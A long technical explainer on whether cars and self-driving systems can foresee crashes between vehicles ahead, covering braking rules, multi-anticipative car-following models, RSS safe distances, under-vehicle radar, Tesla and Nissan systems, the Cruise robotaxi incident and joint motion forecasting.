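Before the deadline, the outcome depends on how quickly the lead driver reacts. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues give a shorter reaction time of 0.75 seconds and a longer one of 2.5 seconds. With the shorter time, the lead vehicle stops 7.5 metres behind the second and nobody crashes. With the longer time, it starts braking a quarter of a second before impact, too late to make much difference. At 0.7 seconds, the ego vehicle would have the same measurements in both cases.

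The 141 metres are also uncertain. If the second lead vehicle is twice as heavy as the lead vehicle, the wreck moves off more slowly and stops at 132 metres. The system that waited for a TTC of 3 seconds would then run into it. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assumed, more pessimistically, that a crashed vehicle stops on the spot. In this example, that would leave the ego vehicle only 115 metres, which is still enough for the system that acted at 1.0 second.

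### Braking as early without a forecast

In this example the forecast is more than a second earlier than the TTC rule, but that doesn't show that the ego vehicle needs the forecast. The TTC rule was late because its simple formula leaves out the second lead vehicle's deceleration.

If the system measures that deceleration and assumes it will continue, it predicts that the second lead vehicle will stop with its rear 124 metres from the ego vehicle's starting point. The ego vehicle would get there after 4.1 seconds at a steady 30 m/s, so the same 3-second threshold triggers braking at 1.1 seconds. The ego vehicle needs 105 metres, only 4 more than with the forecast.

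A system that uses required deceleration decides to brake even earlier. The longer the ego vehicle waits, the harder it must brake to stop within the 124 metres. At 5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop, so it can travel 34 metres before the brakes come on. Allowing for the half-second delay, a system with a threshold of 5 m/s² decides at 0.6 seconds, before the crash between the other two vehicles has become unavoidable.

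| What the system waits for | Time of decision | Distance needed | Space left before the wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead vehicle slows | 2.7 s | 153 m | None: it crashes |
| Simple TTC of 3 s to the second lead vehicle | 2.1 s | 134 m | 7 m |
| The lead driver can neither brake nor swerve in time | 1.8 s | 127 m | 14 m |
| TTC of 3 s, including the second lead vehicle's deceleration | 1.1 s | 105 m | 36 m |
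| The lead driver can no longer brake in time | 1.0 s | 101 m | 40 m |
| Required deceleration of 5 m/s² | 0.6 s | 90 m | 51 m |

Like the forecast, the two rules that use deceleration assume that the second lead vehicle will keep braking. But they need no assumptions about the lead driver's reactions, brakes or steering, because the calculation doesn't include the lead vehicle. They are several-vehicle responses. Their weakness is false activation when the driver of the second lead vehicle brakes only briefly.

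They also work if the lead driver swerves at the last moment and there is no wreck. The second lead vehicle then stops at 124 metres, 17 metres closer than the wreck would have been, because no car has pushed it forward. A system that waited for a crash to become certain would never predict one. If it switched to braking for the second lead vehicle at 1.8 seconds, it would need 127 metres to stop and would hit that vehicle. This supports the argument on Brad Ideas that the red Corsa hardly mattered.

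### Car-following models with several leaders

Traffic researchers had written rules of this kind long before the Tesla video, mostly to explain how people drive. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing's *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models* notes that drivers in dense traffic on German motorways commonly follow 0.9 to 1 second behind the next car. Some follow at 0.3 seconds, well below the reaction time of even a very attentive driver. Nobody could do this safely by watching only the car ahead, so the paper suggests that drivers also watch the cars beyond it. Hoogendoorn and Ossen's *Empirical Analysis of Two-Leader Car-Following Behavior* (2006) found evidence that drivers respond to the second vehicle ahead. *Empirics of multianticipative car-following behavior* reports further evidence from vehicle movements recorded from a helicopter above a motorway.

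Treiber, Kesting and Helbing's model calculates a separate braking term for each vehicle ahead and adds them up:

acceleration = free-road acceleration − braking for the lead vehicle − braking for the second lead vehicle − …

In the version they simulated, each braking term is:

braking = *a* × (desired gap / actual gap)²

desired gap = *s*₀ + *v* × *T* + *v* × closing speed / (2 × √(*a* × *b*))

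Here *v* is the follower's speed, *s*₀ a minimum distance, *T* a time gap, *a* the maximum acceleration and *b* a comfortable deceleration. The paper scales down *s*₀ and *T* when it adds vehicles, so that the extra terms don't make drivers leave larger gaps in steady traffic.

This example applies the model to the three cars above, using the paper's standard values (*s*₀ = 2 metres, *T* = 1.1 seconds, *a* = 1 m/s², *b* = 1.5 m/s²) and leaving out reaction time and errors of judgement. One second after the second lead vehicle starts braking, a follower still travelling at 30 m/s brakes at about 5.2 m/s² if it responds to both vehicles, but at 0.6 m/s² if it responds only to the lead vehicle. The follower that responds to both brakes harder without predicting a crash, or even predicting that the lead vehicle will slow down.

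Treiber and colleagues argue that human drivers cannot reliably estimate the accelerations of other vehicles, so the model leaves them out. A car that tracks the second lead vehicle by radar may estimate them more reliably, which would help the deceleration rules above.

Adding up the terms can cause trouble in other models. Farhi, Haj-Salem and Lebacque (2013), in *Multi-Anticipative Piecewise Linear Car-Following Model*, describe a 1968 model by Bexelius that multiplies each leader's speed difference by a sensitivity and sums the results. Hoogendoorn and colleagues proposed taking the minimum instead:

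acceleration = the smallest value of sensitivity × (leader's speed − own speed), over all the leaders considered

Suppose the lead vehicle is 4 m/s faster than the follower and the second lead vehicle is 8 m/s slower than the follower. With illustrative sensitivities of 0.5 and 0.3 per second, the two terms are +2.0 and −2.4 m/s². Adding them gives a barely noticeable −0.4 m/s², because the lead vehicle's higher speed cancels most of the braking due to the second lead vehicle. Taking the minimum gives −2.4 m/s², which is safer when the lead driver is accelerating towards a braking car, as an inattentive driver might. Treiber and colleagues' sum doesn't have this problem, because its terms for other vehicles can only slow the follower down.

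Farhi and colleagues also use a minimum in their own model, and interpret it as a driver going as fast as every leader allows. Once traffic settles to a steady speed, only the nearest leader matters in their model. The others matter while speeds are changing, because they give the follower earlier notice of braking further ahead.

Eissfeldt and Wagner's *Effects of anticipatory driving in a traffic flow model* came closer to a forecast. In their model, each driver works out the lowest speed that the car in front might choose next, given that car's gap to the vehicle ahead of it and that vehicle's speed. This compares the two other vehicles with each other. With their parameters, the follower in the three-car example would calculate after one second that the lead vehicle might slow to about 21 m/s in the next second, but the lead vehicle continues at 30 m/s. Because the model assumes that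 vehicles never collide, it can predict that the lead driver will brake but not that the lead driver will fail to brake.

### When a crash breaks the safe-distance rule

Most rules for following at a safe distance assume that the lead vehicle can slow down only as fast as its brakes allow. In the example, the impact cuts the lead vehicle's speed by 11 m/s. If that happens in a tenth of a second, the deceleration is about 110 m/s², more than ten times what tyres can normally provide.

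The best-known rule of this kind belongs to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proved that if every car follows the rules and the assumptions hold, none will collide. For one car behind another, the minimum safe distance is:

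*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*₁) − *v*₂² / (2*b*₂)

If the result is negative, the distance is zero. The rear car's speed is *v*₁ and the front car's is *v*₂. The rear car takes time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b*₁ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*₂. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop in the worst case, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

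With the example's half-second delay, no acceleration and braking of 8 m/s² for both cars, the safe distance at 30 m/s is 15 metres. The ego vehicle is 33 metres behind the lead vehicle, 18 more than the formula requires. But the formula is based on the lead vehicle taking 56 metres to stop, and after the crash it takes only 26. That gives the ego vehicle 30 metres less room to stop, so it is 12 metres short and the lead-only system crashes.

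Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car slows faster than the assumed limit. An infinite limit would solve this by treating every car ahead as already stationary. The safe distance in the example would then become 71 metres, and they reject this setting because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

Later papers illustrate the exception with unusual accidents. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, excludes a lead car that a comet brings to a sudden halt, on the grounds that the following car would not be to blame. Koopman and colleagues give the example of a large boulder falling onto the road. A lead car that hits the car ahead of it breaks the same assumption, and this is far more common.

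Longer following distances can partly make up for the lack of a forecast. Hasuo quotes one set of values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time, and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. At 30 m/s, these values give a safe distance of 70 metres. At that distance, an ego vehicle with the same response time could wait until the crash to react and still stop behind the wreck if it braked at 8 m/s², but not if it braked at the 4 m/s² the rule requires.

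Choosing these values for every road is difficult. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum distances between two cars at 25 m/s that ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how hard each car could brake. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and using the worst case within each.

RSS can also account for the second lead vehicle. RSS applies its rules to the ego vehicle and each other vehicle separately, and the ego vehicle follows the most restrictive result. If the ego vehicle can measure the second lead vehicle in the example, it detects an unsafe distance to that vehicle after 1.75 seconds. It then stops in 124 metres, well short of the wreck.

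However, without a crash, the rear of the second lead vehicle would stop at exactly 124 metres, so this comparison leaves no room for the lead vehicle between it and the ego vehicle. If the second lead vehicle is so heavy that the impact barely moves it, the rear of the wreck ends up at about 120 metres, and the ego vehicle hits it at roughly 8 m/s. Allowing for the lead vehicle's length would prevent this second collision without a forecast of the first.

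All of these comparisons include the ego vehicle. To plan an evasive manoeuvre, RSS uses what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "naive prediction", which assumes that another car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, will keep braking at the same rate until it stops. In the example, this method predicts that the lead vehicle will continue at 30 m/s straight through the car in front of it. A forecast of the crash would replace that impossible path with one that ends in a sudden stop.

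### A crash in the next lane

The case for a forecast is strongest in the situation Templeton imagined, where the ego vehicle is one lane to the right of the other two. We keep the example's speeds and distances and assume that the wreck slides into the ego vehicle's lane.

If the ego vehicle reacts to the impact itself, it needs 153 metres to stop. If it waits another second, until the wreck crosses the lane marking, it needs 183 metres. Both distances are too long if the wreck comes to rest across its lane about 141 metres ahead. If the ego vehicle forecast the crash, it could stop in 101 metres, or in 127 metres if it waited until the lead driver could no longer swerve.

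A system could match those distances without a forecast by braking whenever a car in the next lane brakes hard, but it would then also brake for ordinary queues in that lane. A forecast avoids this because the following car in an ordinary queue still has time to stop.

Even a correct forecast of the impact doesn't show where the vehicles will go afterwards. Templeton thought a car might predict "a bit" of what follows a crash, but called it chaotic. The system may therefore do better to brake in stages. In the example, the ego vehicle could decide at 1.0 second to brake gently, at 3 m/s², and switch to full braking only once the impact had happened. It would stop in 131 metres, 10 metres short of the wreck. If the lead driver avoided the crash, the ego vehicle would only have slowed a little.

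Second impacts are common enough to plan for. *Vehicle Dynamics Control after Impacts in Multiple-Event Accidents* (2013), a doctoral thesis, reported that at least one vehicle suffers more than one harmful event in about a quarter of all passenger-vehicle accidents. That figure includes cars that hit a barrier after a first impact, so the share in which a car enters another driver's lane must be smaller.

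A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed what can happen when a self-driving system does not foresee a collision between other road users, in this case a car and a pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, reconstructs it from an investigation commissioned by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the robotaxi. The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light as a woman was crossing the road ahead against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran her over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

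The robotaxi was tracking both the Nissan and the woman, and its recorded data showed them on a collision course. But according to the investigation, its software "did not consider the potential of a collision" between them. The software lost track of the woman when the Nissan hit her. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and immediate braking would have been just enough to avoid her. The software took about half a second to command hard braking, and the robotaxi had slowed by 0.5 mph when it hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

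The robotaxi could have avoided the second collision without forecasting the first. The Nissan carried the woman for 1.73 seconds before she entered the robotaxi's lane, so about 2.5 seconds passed between the two impacts. A car travelling at about 19 mph and braking at 8 m/s² stops in little more than a second. Recognising the first collision as it happened would therefore have left enough time to stop, but not at the 30 m/s in the example. Koopman also points out that the robotaxi had accelerated towards the woman while she was still crossing in front of it, because it predicted that she would be clear in time. If it had slowed down for her, as California's rules appear to require, it might have avoided her.

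During Cruise's first analysis, staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagreed, writing that it is quite foreseeable that a vehicle would hit a pedestrian and throw them into another lane. He recommended that robotaxis be able to detect nearby crashes and reduce the risks from them.

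## How can a car measure a vehicle hidden behind the one it follows?

In the three-car example, every rule that stopped the ego vehicle in time relied on measurements of the second lead vehicle, which the lead vehicle may hide completely. Some production cars have measured the second lead vehicle with radar, whose signal can pass under the lead vehicle and return the same way.

### Distance and speed from an echo

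A radar sends out radio waves and measures how long the echo takes. The waves travel to the object and back at the speed of light, *c*, so:

distance = *c* × delay / 2

The echo from a car 33 metres ahead returns after 0.22 millionths of a second. Car radars usually measure this delay indirectly, with the method that He, Meng and colleagues describe in *See Through Vehicles* (2024). The radar transmits a signal whose frequency rises steadily, and mixes the returning echo with the signal it is transmitting at that moment. The transmitted frequency rises while the signal travels to the car and back, so the difference between the two frequencies gives the delay.

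Closing speed comes from the *Doppler shift*, the change in the echo's frequency when the gap is shrinking or growing:

Doppler shift = 2 × closing speed / wavelength

Most car radars work at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. A closing speed of 8 m/s therefore shifts the echo's frequency by about 4,100 cycles a second. The radar measures this shift by comparing the echoes of successive sweeps, and finds the object's direction by comparing the signals at several antennas.

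In the example, the second lead vehicle has been braking for one second when the radar receives two echoes from its lane, one from 33 metres away with no closing speed and one from 63.5 metres away with a closing speed of 8 m/s. A single vehicle could not produce both, because its parts stay the same distance apart, while the gap between these two reflecting points is shrinking at 8 m/s. The points are also about 30 metres apart, nearly twice the length of an articulated lorry.

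This reasoning fails if one of the echoes is a ghost. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (2023), a review of the field, describes a "double bounce", in which the signal travels to a vehicle and back twice. This creates a false object at twice the real distance and closing speed. A lead vehicle 33 metres away and closing at 4 m/s would produce a ghost at 66 metres and 8 m/s, much like a second vehicle braking hard. In the earlier example, the lead vehicle's closing speed is zero, so its ghost's would be zero too, and the 8 m/s echo must come from something else.

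Software can look for ghosts by checking for a real object halfway to each suspect echo, one of the tests He and colleagues use. The test is less reliable in evenly spaced traffic. Before anyone brakes in the example, the lead vehicle's ghost would be at 66 metres and the real second lead vehicle at 67.5, both with no closing speed, so a poorly designed filter could delete the real vehicle.

### The route under the lead vehicle

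The road surface reflects these signals like a mirror because its bumps are typically smaller than the wavelength, as *MCRB on DOA Estimation for Automotive MIMO Radar* (2023) explains. Signals that meet the road at a shallow angle bounce off it this way.

Suppose the radar is 30 centimetres above a flat road and the signal hits the second lead vehicle's bumper at the same height. If that vehicle is 63.5 metres away, the signal bounces off the road halfway there, just behind the lead vehicle, and is only about 5 centimetres above the road when it emerges from under the lead vehicle's front. The detour adds less than 3 millimetres to the distance, so the radar doesn't need to correct for it.

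Solomitckii, Semkin and colleagues tested this route at Tampere University in Finland (*Near-Ground Propagation Measurements for Vehicular Deployments*). They put a radar on a tripod behind a parked Kia Ceed and had a Saab drive away on the other side at up to 4 m/s. With the antennas 30 centimetres above the ground, the Saab's echo was on average 17 decibels (about 50 times) weaker than it would have been in the open. Raising the antennas to 50 centimetres weakened the echo by another 10 decibels.

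Shorter gaps weakened the signal more. With 1 to 1.5 metres in front of and behind the Kia, the loss was about 40 decibels, and the team called radar detection "questionable". At about 2.2 metres, the loss fell to 10 decibels. Geometry explains much of this difference. With gaps of 1 metre, a signal that bounces off the road under the middle of the Kia would have to pass the bumpers at a height of 21 centimetres, but the front bumper comes down to 18. With gaps of 2.2 metres, the signal would pass at 15 centimetres, below the front bumper.

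Distance also weakens the echo. *Optically Transparent Meta-Grating Embedded in Rear Windshields for Automotive Radar Detection* (2026) states the standard rule that echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, and cites a current radar chip whose maker claims it can detect a car at up to 200 metres. An extra loss of 17 decibels would cut that range to about 75 metres, and a loss of 27 decibels would cut it to about 42. The second lead vehicle in the example would be within range at the smaller loss but not at the larger one. These are rough estimates, because Solomitckii and colleagues measured the loss at 27.7 GHz, with the Saab no more than 15 metres beyond the Kia. The estimated ranges may also be too short, since the loss tended to shrink as the gaps grew.

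The best measured detection rate comes from a research prototype in China, described in *mmOVD+* by He, Meng and colleagues. The team fitted a car with two radars on each side, 25 centimetres above the ground and close to the tyres, and drove it 324 kilometres on crowded roads at up to about 70 km/h. Other vehicles became fully hidden 226 times, and the system detected 93.8% of these events, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. It raised the alarm within half a second on average. Wet roads made little difference on the one day the team tested them.

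However, the hidden vehicles were to the side of the car, beyond a vehicle in the next lane, not two vehicles ahead in the same lane. The distances were therefore much shorter than on a motorway, and the signal passed under the width of the blocking vehicle instead of its length. The system also missed several hidden trucks because their undersides were too high for the radars to detect.

A half-second delay would be short enough in the example. If the rule that includes the second lead vehicle's deceleration acted at 1.6 seconds instead of 1.1, the ego vehicle would stop in 119 metres, still 22 metres short of the wreck. A radar already tracking the hidden vehicle before it braked might need less time, if it didn't lose the track. He and colleagues found that echoes from hidden vehicles jumped around from frame to frame and sometimes split into several clusters.

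### Infiniti and Nissan's warning

Infiniti, Nissan's luxury brand, sold a system that used this route before Tesla announced its own. According to Popular Science's *A Car That Predicts Danger* (2014), Predictive Forward Collision Warning first appeared on the 2014 Infiniti Q50, and the 2015 Murano was the first Nissan to have it. A radar in the bumper tracks the lead vehicle and sends its beam under that vehicle to scan the road beyond. If the system detects a problem, such as a slow or stopped car, it beeps and flashes a light on the dashboard. Popular Science put its range at about 390 feet (119 metres) but did not specify whether that applied to a hidden vehicle.

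Infiniti's *Predictive Forward Collision Warning* describes a system that senses the distance and relative speed of both the lead vehicle and the one in front of it. In Infiniti's illustration, the second vehicle ahead slows suddenly and the lead driver brakes too late, but the system has already alerted the Q50's driver by then. The alert requires only the second vehicle's motion relative to the Q50. Despite the word "predictive" in the name, Infiniti does not claim that the system calculates whether the two vehicles ahead will collide.

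Nissan still offers the function as Intelligent Forward Collision Warning. In the 2025 Leaf's owner's manual, Nissan describes it as an alert for sudden braking by a second vehicle ahead in the same lane and adds that the system "will not avoid a collision". A separate system applies the brakes.

Nissan's manual for the 2025 Qashqai lists the conditions in which the warning may fail. If the vehicle ahead is too close, it obstructs the radar beam, as the Kia did in Finland. The system doesn't work when the vehicle ahead is as narrow as a motorcycle, or on steep downhill slopes and sharp curves. Heavy rain, snow, spray, dirt on the sensor, tunnels and other radars can also stop it from detecting a vehicle. On winding or hilly roads, it may detect a vehicle in another lane and sound the alarm unexpectedly. A lane 3.5 metres wide spans only about three degrees at 63.5 metres, so a small error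 in the measured direction can make the system place the hidden vehicle in the wrong lane.

These Nissan instructions do not give a detection rate or a maximum distance for hidden vehicles. The system went on sale more than ten years ago, but there appears to be no published independent test of how often it detects a hidden vehicle.

### Tesla's radar and its removal

Tesla went further and used radar measurements of the hidden vehicle to control the car's speed. In the release notes for its version 8 software of September 2016, reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor*, Tesla wrote that Autopilot "controls for two cars ahead using radar echo". The company promised that Autopilot would react faster to heavy braking it could not otherwise see and respond better when the lead vehicle left the lane.

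According to Tesla's announcement, the company rewrote the processing so that the same radar hardware could report six times as many objects. The radar took a new snapshot every tenth of a second. In a call with journalists transcribed in Electrek's *Elon Musk explains Tesla Autopilot’s new capacity to see ahead*, Musk guessed that the radar was about a foot (30 centimetres) above the ground and expected it to work even if the lead vehicle had six inches (15 centimetres) of clearance or less. Those figures are close to the ones in Finland, where the antennas were at 30 centimetres and the researchers measured clearances of 13 to 16 centimetres on five passenger cars. Musk said the signal could also get around the lead vehicle or through its windows.

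Fortune (2016) reported that version 8 would start by gathering radar data and would not immediately change how Autopilot made decisions. The data gathering concerned stationary objects such as bridges and signs. Autopilot could already have responded to moving vehicles two cars ahead, which would reconcile the report with the release notes.

One owner's report suggests that a Tesla did brake for a hidden car. Electrek quoted a Model S driver in Florida who was following a truck at about 60 mph with Autopilot on. The display showed a car in front of the truck that the driver could not see. The Tesla braked hard while the truck was still moving at normal speed, and a moment later the truck swerved onto the shoulder to avoid the car, which had stopped for debris. If the report is accurate, the Tesla responded to more than the vehicle directly ahead. The driver called it emergency braking, but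 that would be surprising if automatic emergency braking still needed confirmation from the camera, because the truck blocked the view. Cruise control could have braked instead, particularly since version 8 had allowed it to apply the brakes faster. Neither this owner nor the driver in the A2 video left public data to check, and there appears to be no independent measurement of how reliably Tesla's radar detected hidden vehicles.

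Tesla then stopped fitting the radar to Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America in May 2021 (Claims Journal, *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot*, 2021). It made the same change to the Model S and Model X in mid-February 2022, according to Nedelea's *After Model 3, Y Tesla Removes Radar From Model S, X* (2022).

Safety raters reacted at once. Krisher (2021) reported for the Associated Press that NHTSA had removed the marks on its website showing that the new Model 3 and Model Y had forward collision warning and AEB. Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, withdrew its top recommendation, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to do the same. Consumer Reports later restored the Model 3's status after testing, and Nedelea wrote that the institute was also satisfied once it had tested the cars. But those ratings concern warning and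 braking in general, so they don't show that the cameras replaced the radar's view of a vehicle two cars ahead.

The change appears to be permanent. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) described Tesla in October as still relying on cameras. A self-published Chinese post, *老款Model S还带雷达，新款为啥全都给砍掉了？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), reports that all of Tesla's current models use only cameras, and that the company switched off a high-resolution radar it had fitted to some Model S and Model X cars. The post attributes the decision to Musk's view that adding radar makes the combined signal noisier. For example, a camera and a radar may disagree about a road sign, and the car has to choose which reading to use. This is a reasonable concern about false activations, but removing radar doesn't help the car measure a vehicle that no camera can see.

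*Collision Avoidance Assist*, a section of Tesla's current Model S manual, states that forward collision warning monitors up to about 160 metres of the driving path. The section doesn't mention vehicles hidden behind the one ahead. A camera-only Tesla can measure the second vehicle ahead if part of it is visible, for instance through the lead vehicle's windows. If a lorry hides it completely, the car has nothing to measure until the lorry reacts or moves aside.

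### Cameras, lidar and imaging radar

The table compares ways of measuring a hidden vehicle. The 75-metre figure is the rough estimate above. The detection rate comes from the Chinese prototype, in tests where the hidden vehicles were to the side.

| Method | Range | Delay | Main causes of failure | Measured detection of fully hidden vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar under the lead vehicle | Perhaps 75 m or more | About 0.5 s in the prototype | Short gaps, high antennas, ghosts | 93.8%, none published for production systems |
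| Camera | 160 m for Tesla's warning, with a clear view | Several frames to estimate speed | No part visible, darkness, glare | Cannot measure them |
| Roof-mounted lidar | Depends on the view over the lead vehicle | Usually at least two scans to estimate speed | Tall lead vehicle, heavy rain or snow | Cannot measure them |
| Imaging radar | Same route as ordinary radar | Similar to ordinary radar | Same as ordinary radar | No figure found |
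| Message from the hidden vehicle | Depends on the radio or mobile network | Depends on the radio or mobile network | No transmitter, poor position data | Not applicable |

A camera has a narrow view past the lead vehicle. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 33 metres ahead, it hides a strip about 3.5 metres wide at the distance of the second lead vehicle, roughly a full lane. The hidden car comes into view only on a bend, or if one of the drivers keeps well to one side. The camera may see it through the lead vehicle's windows, but not if the lead vehicle is a van. He and colleagues note that camera and lidar methods for detecting hidden vehicles generally work only when a large part of the vehicle is still visible.

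Even when an ordinary camera can see part of the second lead vehicle, it has to estimate closing speed from how the image changes. In the example, the vehicle's image grows by only 6% during the first second of braking. But a camera can detect brake lights, which radar can't, and they come on before the vehicle has lost much speed.

*Lidar* measures distance by timing laser pulses, and Lambert points out that it works as well at night as in daylight. A lidar on the roof can also detect objects beyond a low car. If it were 2 metres above the road and the lead vehicle were a hatchback 1.5 metres tall, about 35 metres ahead, it could detect anything more than about 1.1 metres above the road at the second lead vehicle's position, including the top 40 centimetres of another hatchback. If the lead vehicle were a lorry, the lidar would detect nothing behind it.

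A higher position does not solve the problem for radar either. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested roadside radar and found that it missed more vehicles in dense traffic, partly because large vehicles hid others. Under-car detection needs the radar to be as low as possible.

*Imaging radar*, the 4D radar that also measures height, produces a more detailed picture than older designs. In principle, it could recognise an echo that had bounced off the road, because it would arrive from slightly below, as if from a mirror image of the car under the surface. At 63.5 metres, however, the mirror image is only about half a degree below the direct line to the bumper, so the radar would need very fine vertical resolution to tell them apart. The extra detail also can't help if the lead vehicle blocks the signal.

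### Messages from the hidden vehicle

The second lead vehicle could also send its position, speed and deceleration by radio in an emergency-brake message, so a following car would not have to estimate the deceleration from several radar frames. In the example, the earliest braking rule acted 0.6 seconds after the second lead vehicle started to brake, so a message that took 0.2 seconds to arrive would be early enough for any of the rules.

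Radio messages also get past the lead vehicle more easily than radar does, because they travel only one way. In the tests in Finland, with gaps of 1 to 1.5 metres and antennas at 30 centimetres, a communication signal passing under the Kia lost 16 decibels, while the radar signal lost 40. The receiving car must still identify which vehicle sent the message. In *Sensing Hidden Vehicles by Exploiting Multi-Path V2V Transmission*, Han, Ko and colleagues (2018) proposed calculating the sender's position, shape and direction from the different paths its signal takes. They tested the method only in simulation, and it requires the hidden car to transmit specially designed signals from several antennas.

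Euro NCAP, Europe's main car safety rating programme, has begun to reward cars for sending and receiving hazard messages. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) awards up to 3 of the 40 points for driver assistance for them. A car can earn points for sending eight kinds of information, including a stopped or broken-down vehicle, a crash it has been in, and poor road conditions. It can also earn points for receiving these and two more, traffic jams and the flashing lights of emergency or service vehicles. Each kind sent or received is worth 0.15 points, but each kind sent is worth 0.2 if the car can communicate both directly with nearby vehicles and through a shared cloud service. A car can earn at most 2.5 points with one type of communication and 3 with both.

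Hard braking is not on the list, so the second lead vehicle in the example would have nothing to report until the lead vehicle hit it. Even if the message arrived instantly, an ego vehicle that began responding only then would hit the wreck, as the lead-only system did. The protocol also rewards informing the driver, not braking, and the driver would need time to react. Euro NCAP requires the information to arrive "in due time" before the car reaches the hazard but doesn't set a maximum delay in seconds. That requirement suits a warning about a broken-down car around the next bend better than one about a vehicle that has just started braking 60 metres ahead.

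Even a message designed to warn of braking works only if the hidden car has a compatible transmitter. If one car in ten had one, nine out of ten hidden cars would brake without sending a warning. Radar can detect cars of any age because it doesn't need them to have a transmitter.

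## Do self-driving systems forecast collisions between other vehicles?

To merge or turn across oncoming traffic, a self-driving car must estimate where other road users will be several seconds later, even when none of them is about to hit it. This is called *motion forecasting*, and it estimates road users' future paths from their recent movement and the road layout. Forecasts for two vehicles contain most of what a system needs to detect that they will hit each other. In published research, however, a predicted collision between them is usually a mistake, and researchers count it as an error when scoring their models.

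### From tracks to a planned path

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes traffic recordings that researchers use to build and compare forecasting models. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes this Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds 574 hours of traffic from six cities, in more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. A model receives about one second of data on each road user's position, size, heading and speed, recorded ten times a second. It also receives a map of the lanes, road edges, stop signs and crossings, and the state of the traffic lights. It must then forecast how the road users will move over the next eight seconds. The crash in the three-car example came 2.74 seconds after the second lead vehicle began to brake, well within that period.

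These inputs are better than those a car has while driving, because Waymo's software produced the tracks after the drive, with more computing power and later frames to correct earlier ones. The tracks have gaps where something blocked the sensors' view.

A driver approaching a junction may turn or go straight on, so a single forecast path would often be wrong. Models therefore forecast several paths for each road user, often six, and estimate how likely each one is. Ettinger and colleagues found that assuming a constant velocity gave an average error of 11 metres over eight seconds. A simple neural network that used only each vehicle's recent movement reduced the error to 2.6 metres, and adding the map, the traffic lights and the other road users halved it to 1.3 metres. The comparison favours the networks, because the error is measured from the closest of six paths and the constant-velocity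 method had only one.

A *planner* then compares possible paths for the ego vehicle against these forecasts. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives a typical scoring rule, modelled on the one in a public driving benchmark called NAVSIM:

score = safety × (*w*₁ × time margin + *w*₂ × progress + *w*₃ × comfort) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃)

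Each term runs from 0 to 1, and engineers choose the weights *w*₁ to *w*₃. The safety term is lower if a path leads to a forecast collision, and the sooner the collision, the lower the term. The safety term multiplies the rest of the score, so a fast and comfortable path that ends in a crash scores badly. The planner picks the path with the highest score.

A crash between two other vehicles affects this score only if it changes where the forecast puts them. In the version of the three-car example where the other two vehicles are in the next lane, if the forecast keeps them both there, the ego vehicle loses progress by braking and gains nothing. Braking scores better only if the forecast includes the impact and the wreck's slide into the ego vehicle's lane.

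### Separate and joint forecasts

Most forecasting models produce a separate list of paths for each vehicle. The model may use the movements of every vehicle in view to do this, but its output does not state which path of one vehicle goes with which path of another. A *joint forecast* consists of whole scenes, each with one path for every vehicle and a single weight for the combination. A survey, *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), writes the two kinds as follows, where *s*₁ is the future path of vehicle 1 and so on:

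separate: *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ)

joint: *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ)

An example with the two vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle shows why the difference matters for crashes. The second lead vehicle has started braking. A separate forecast gives a 50% chance that it will keep braking and a 50% chance that it will ease off. Another separate forecast gives a 50% chance that the lead vehicle will brake and a 50% chance that it will carry on at the same speed. The two collide only if the second lead vehicle keeps braking and the lead vehicle carries on:

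chance of a crash = chance that the second lead vehicle keeps braking × chance that the lead vehicle carries on if it does

The separate forecasts supply the first number on the right, but not the second.

| The lead driver | Chance of carrying on if the second lead vehicle keeps braking | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the vehicle ahead and always reacts | 0% | 0% |
| Takes no notice of it | 50% | 25% |
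| Is distracted by whatever makes the other driver keep braking | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, one driver could be slowing down to look at an accident on the opposite carriageway while the other looks at it too and forgets to brake. Each vehicle taken alone has the same 50% chances in all three rows, so the separate forecasts are identical. Multiplying them gives 25%, but this assumes that the drivers ignore each other, which is rarely true of two cars in one lane. A joint forecast gives each combination a weight, so a system can add up the weights of the combinations in which the vehicles collide.

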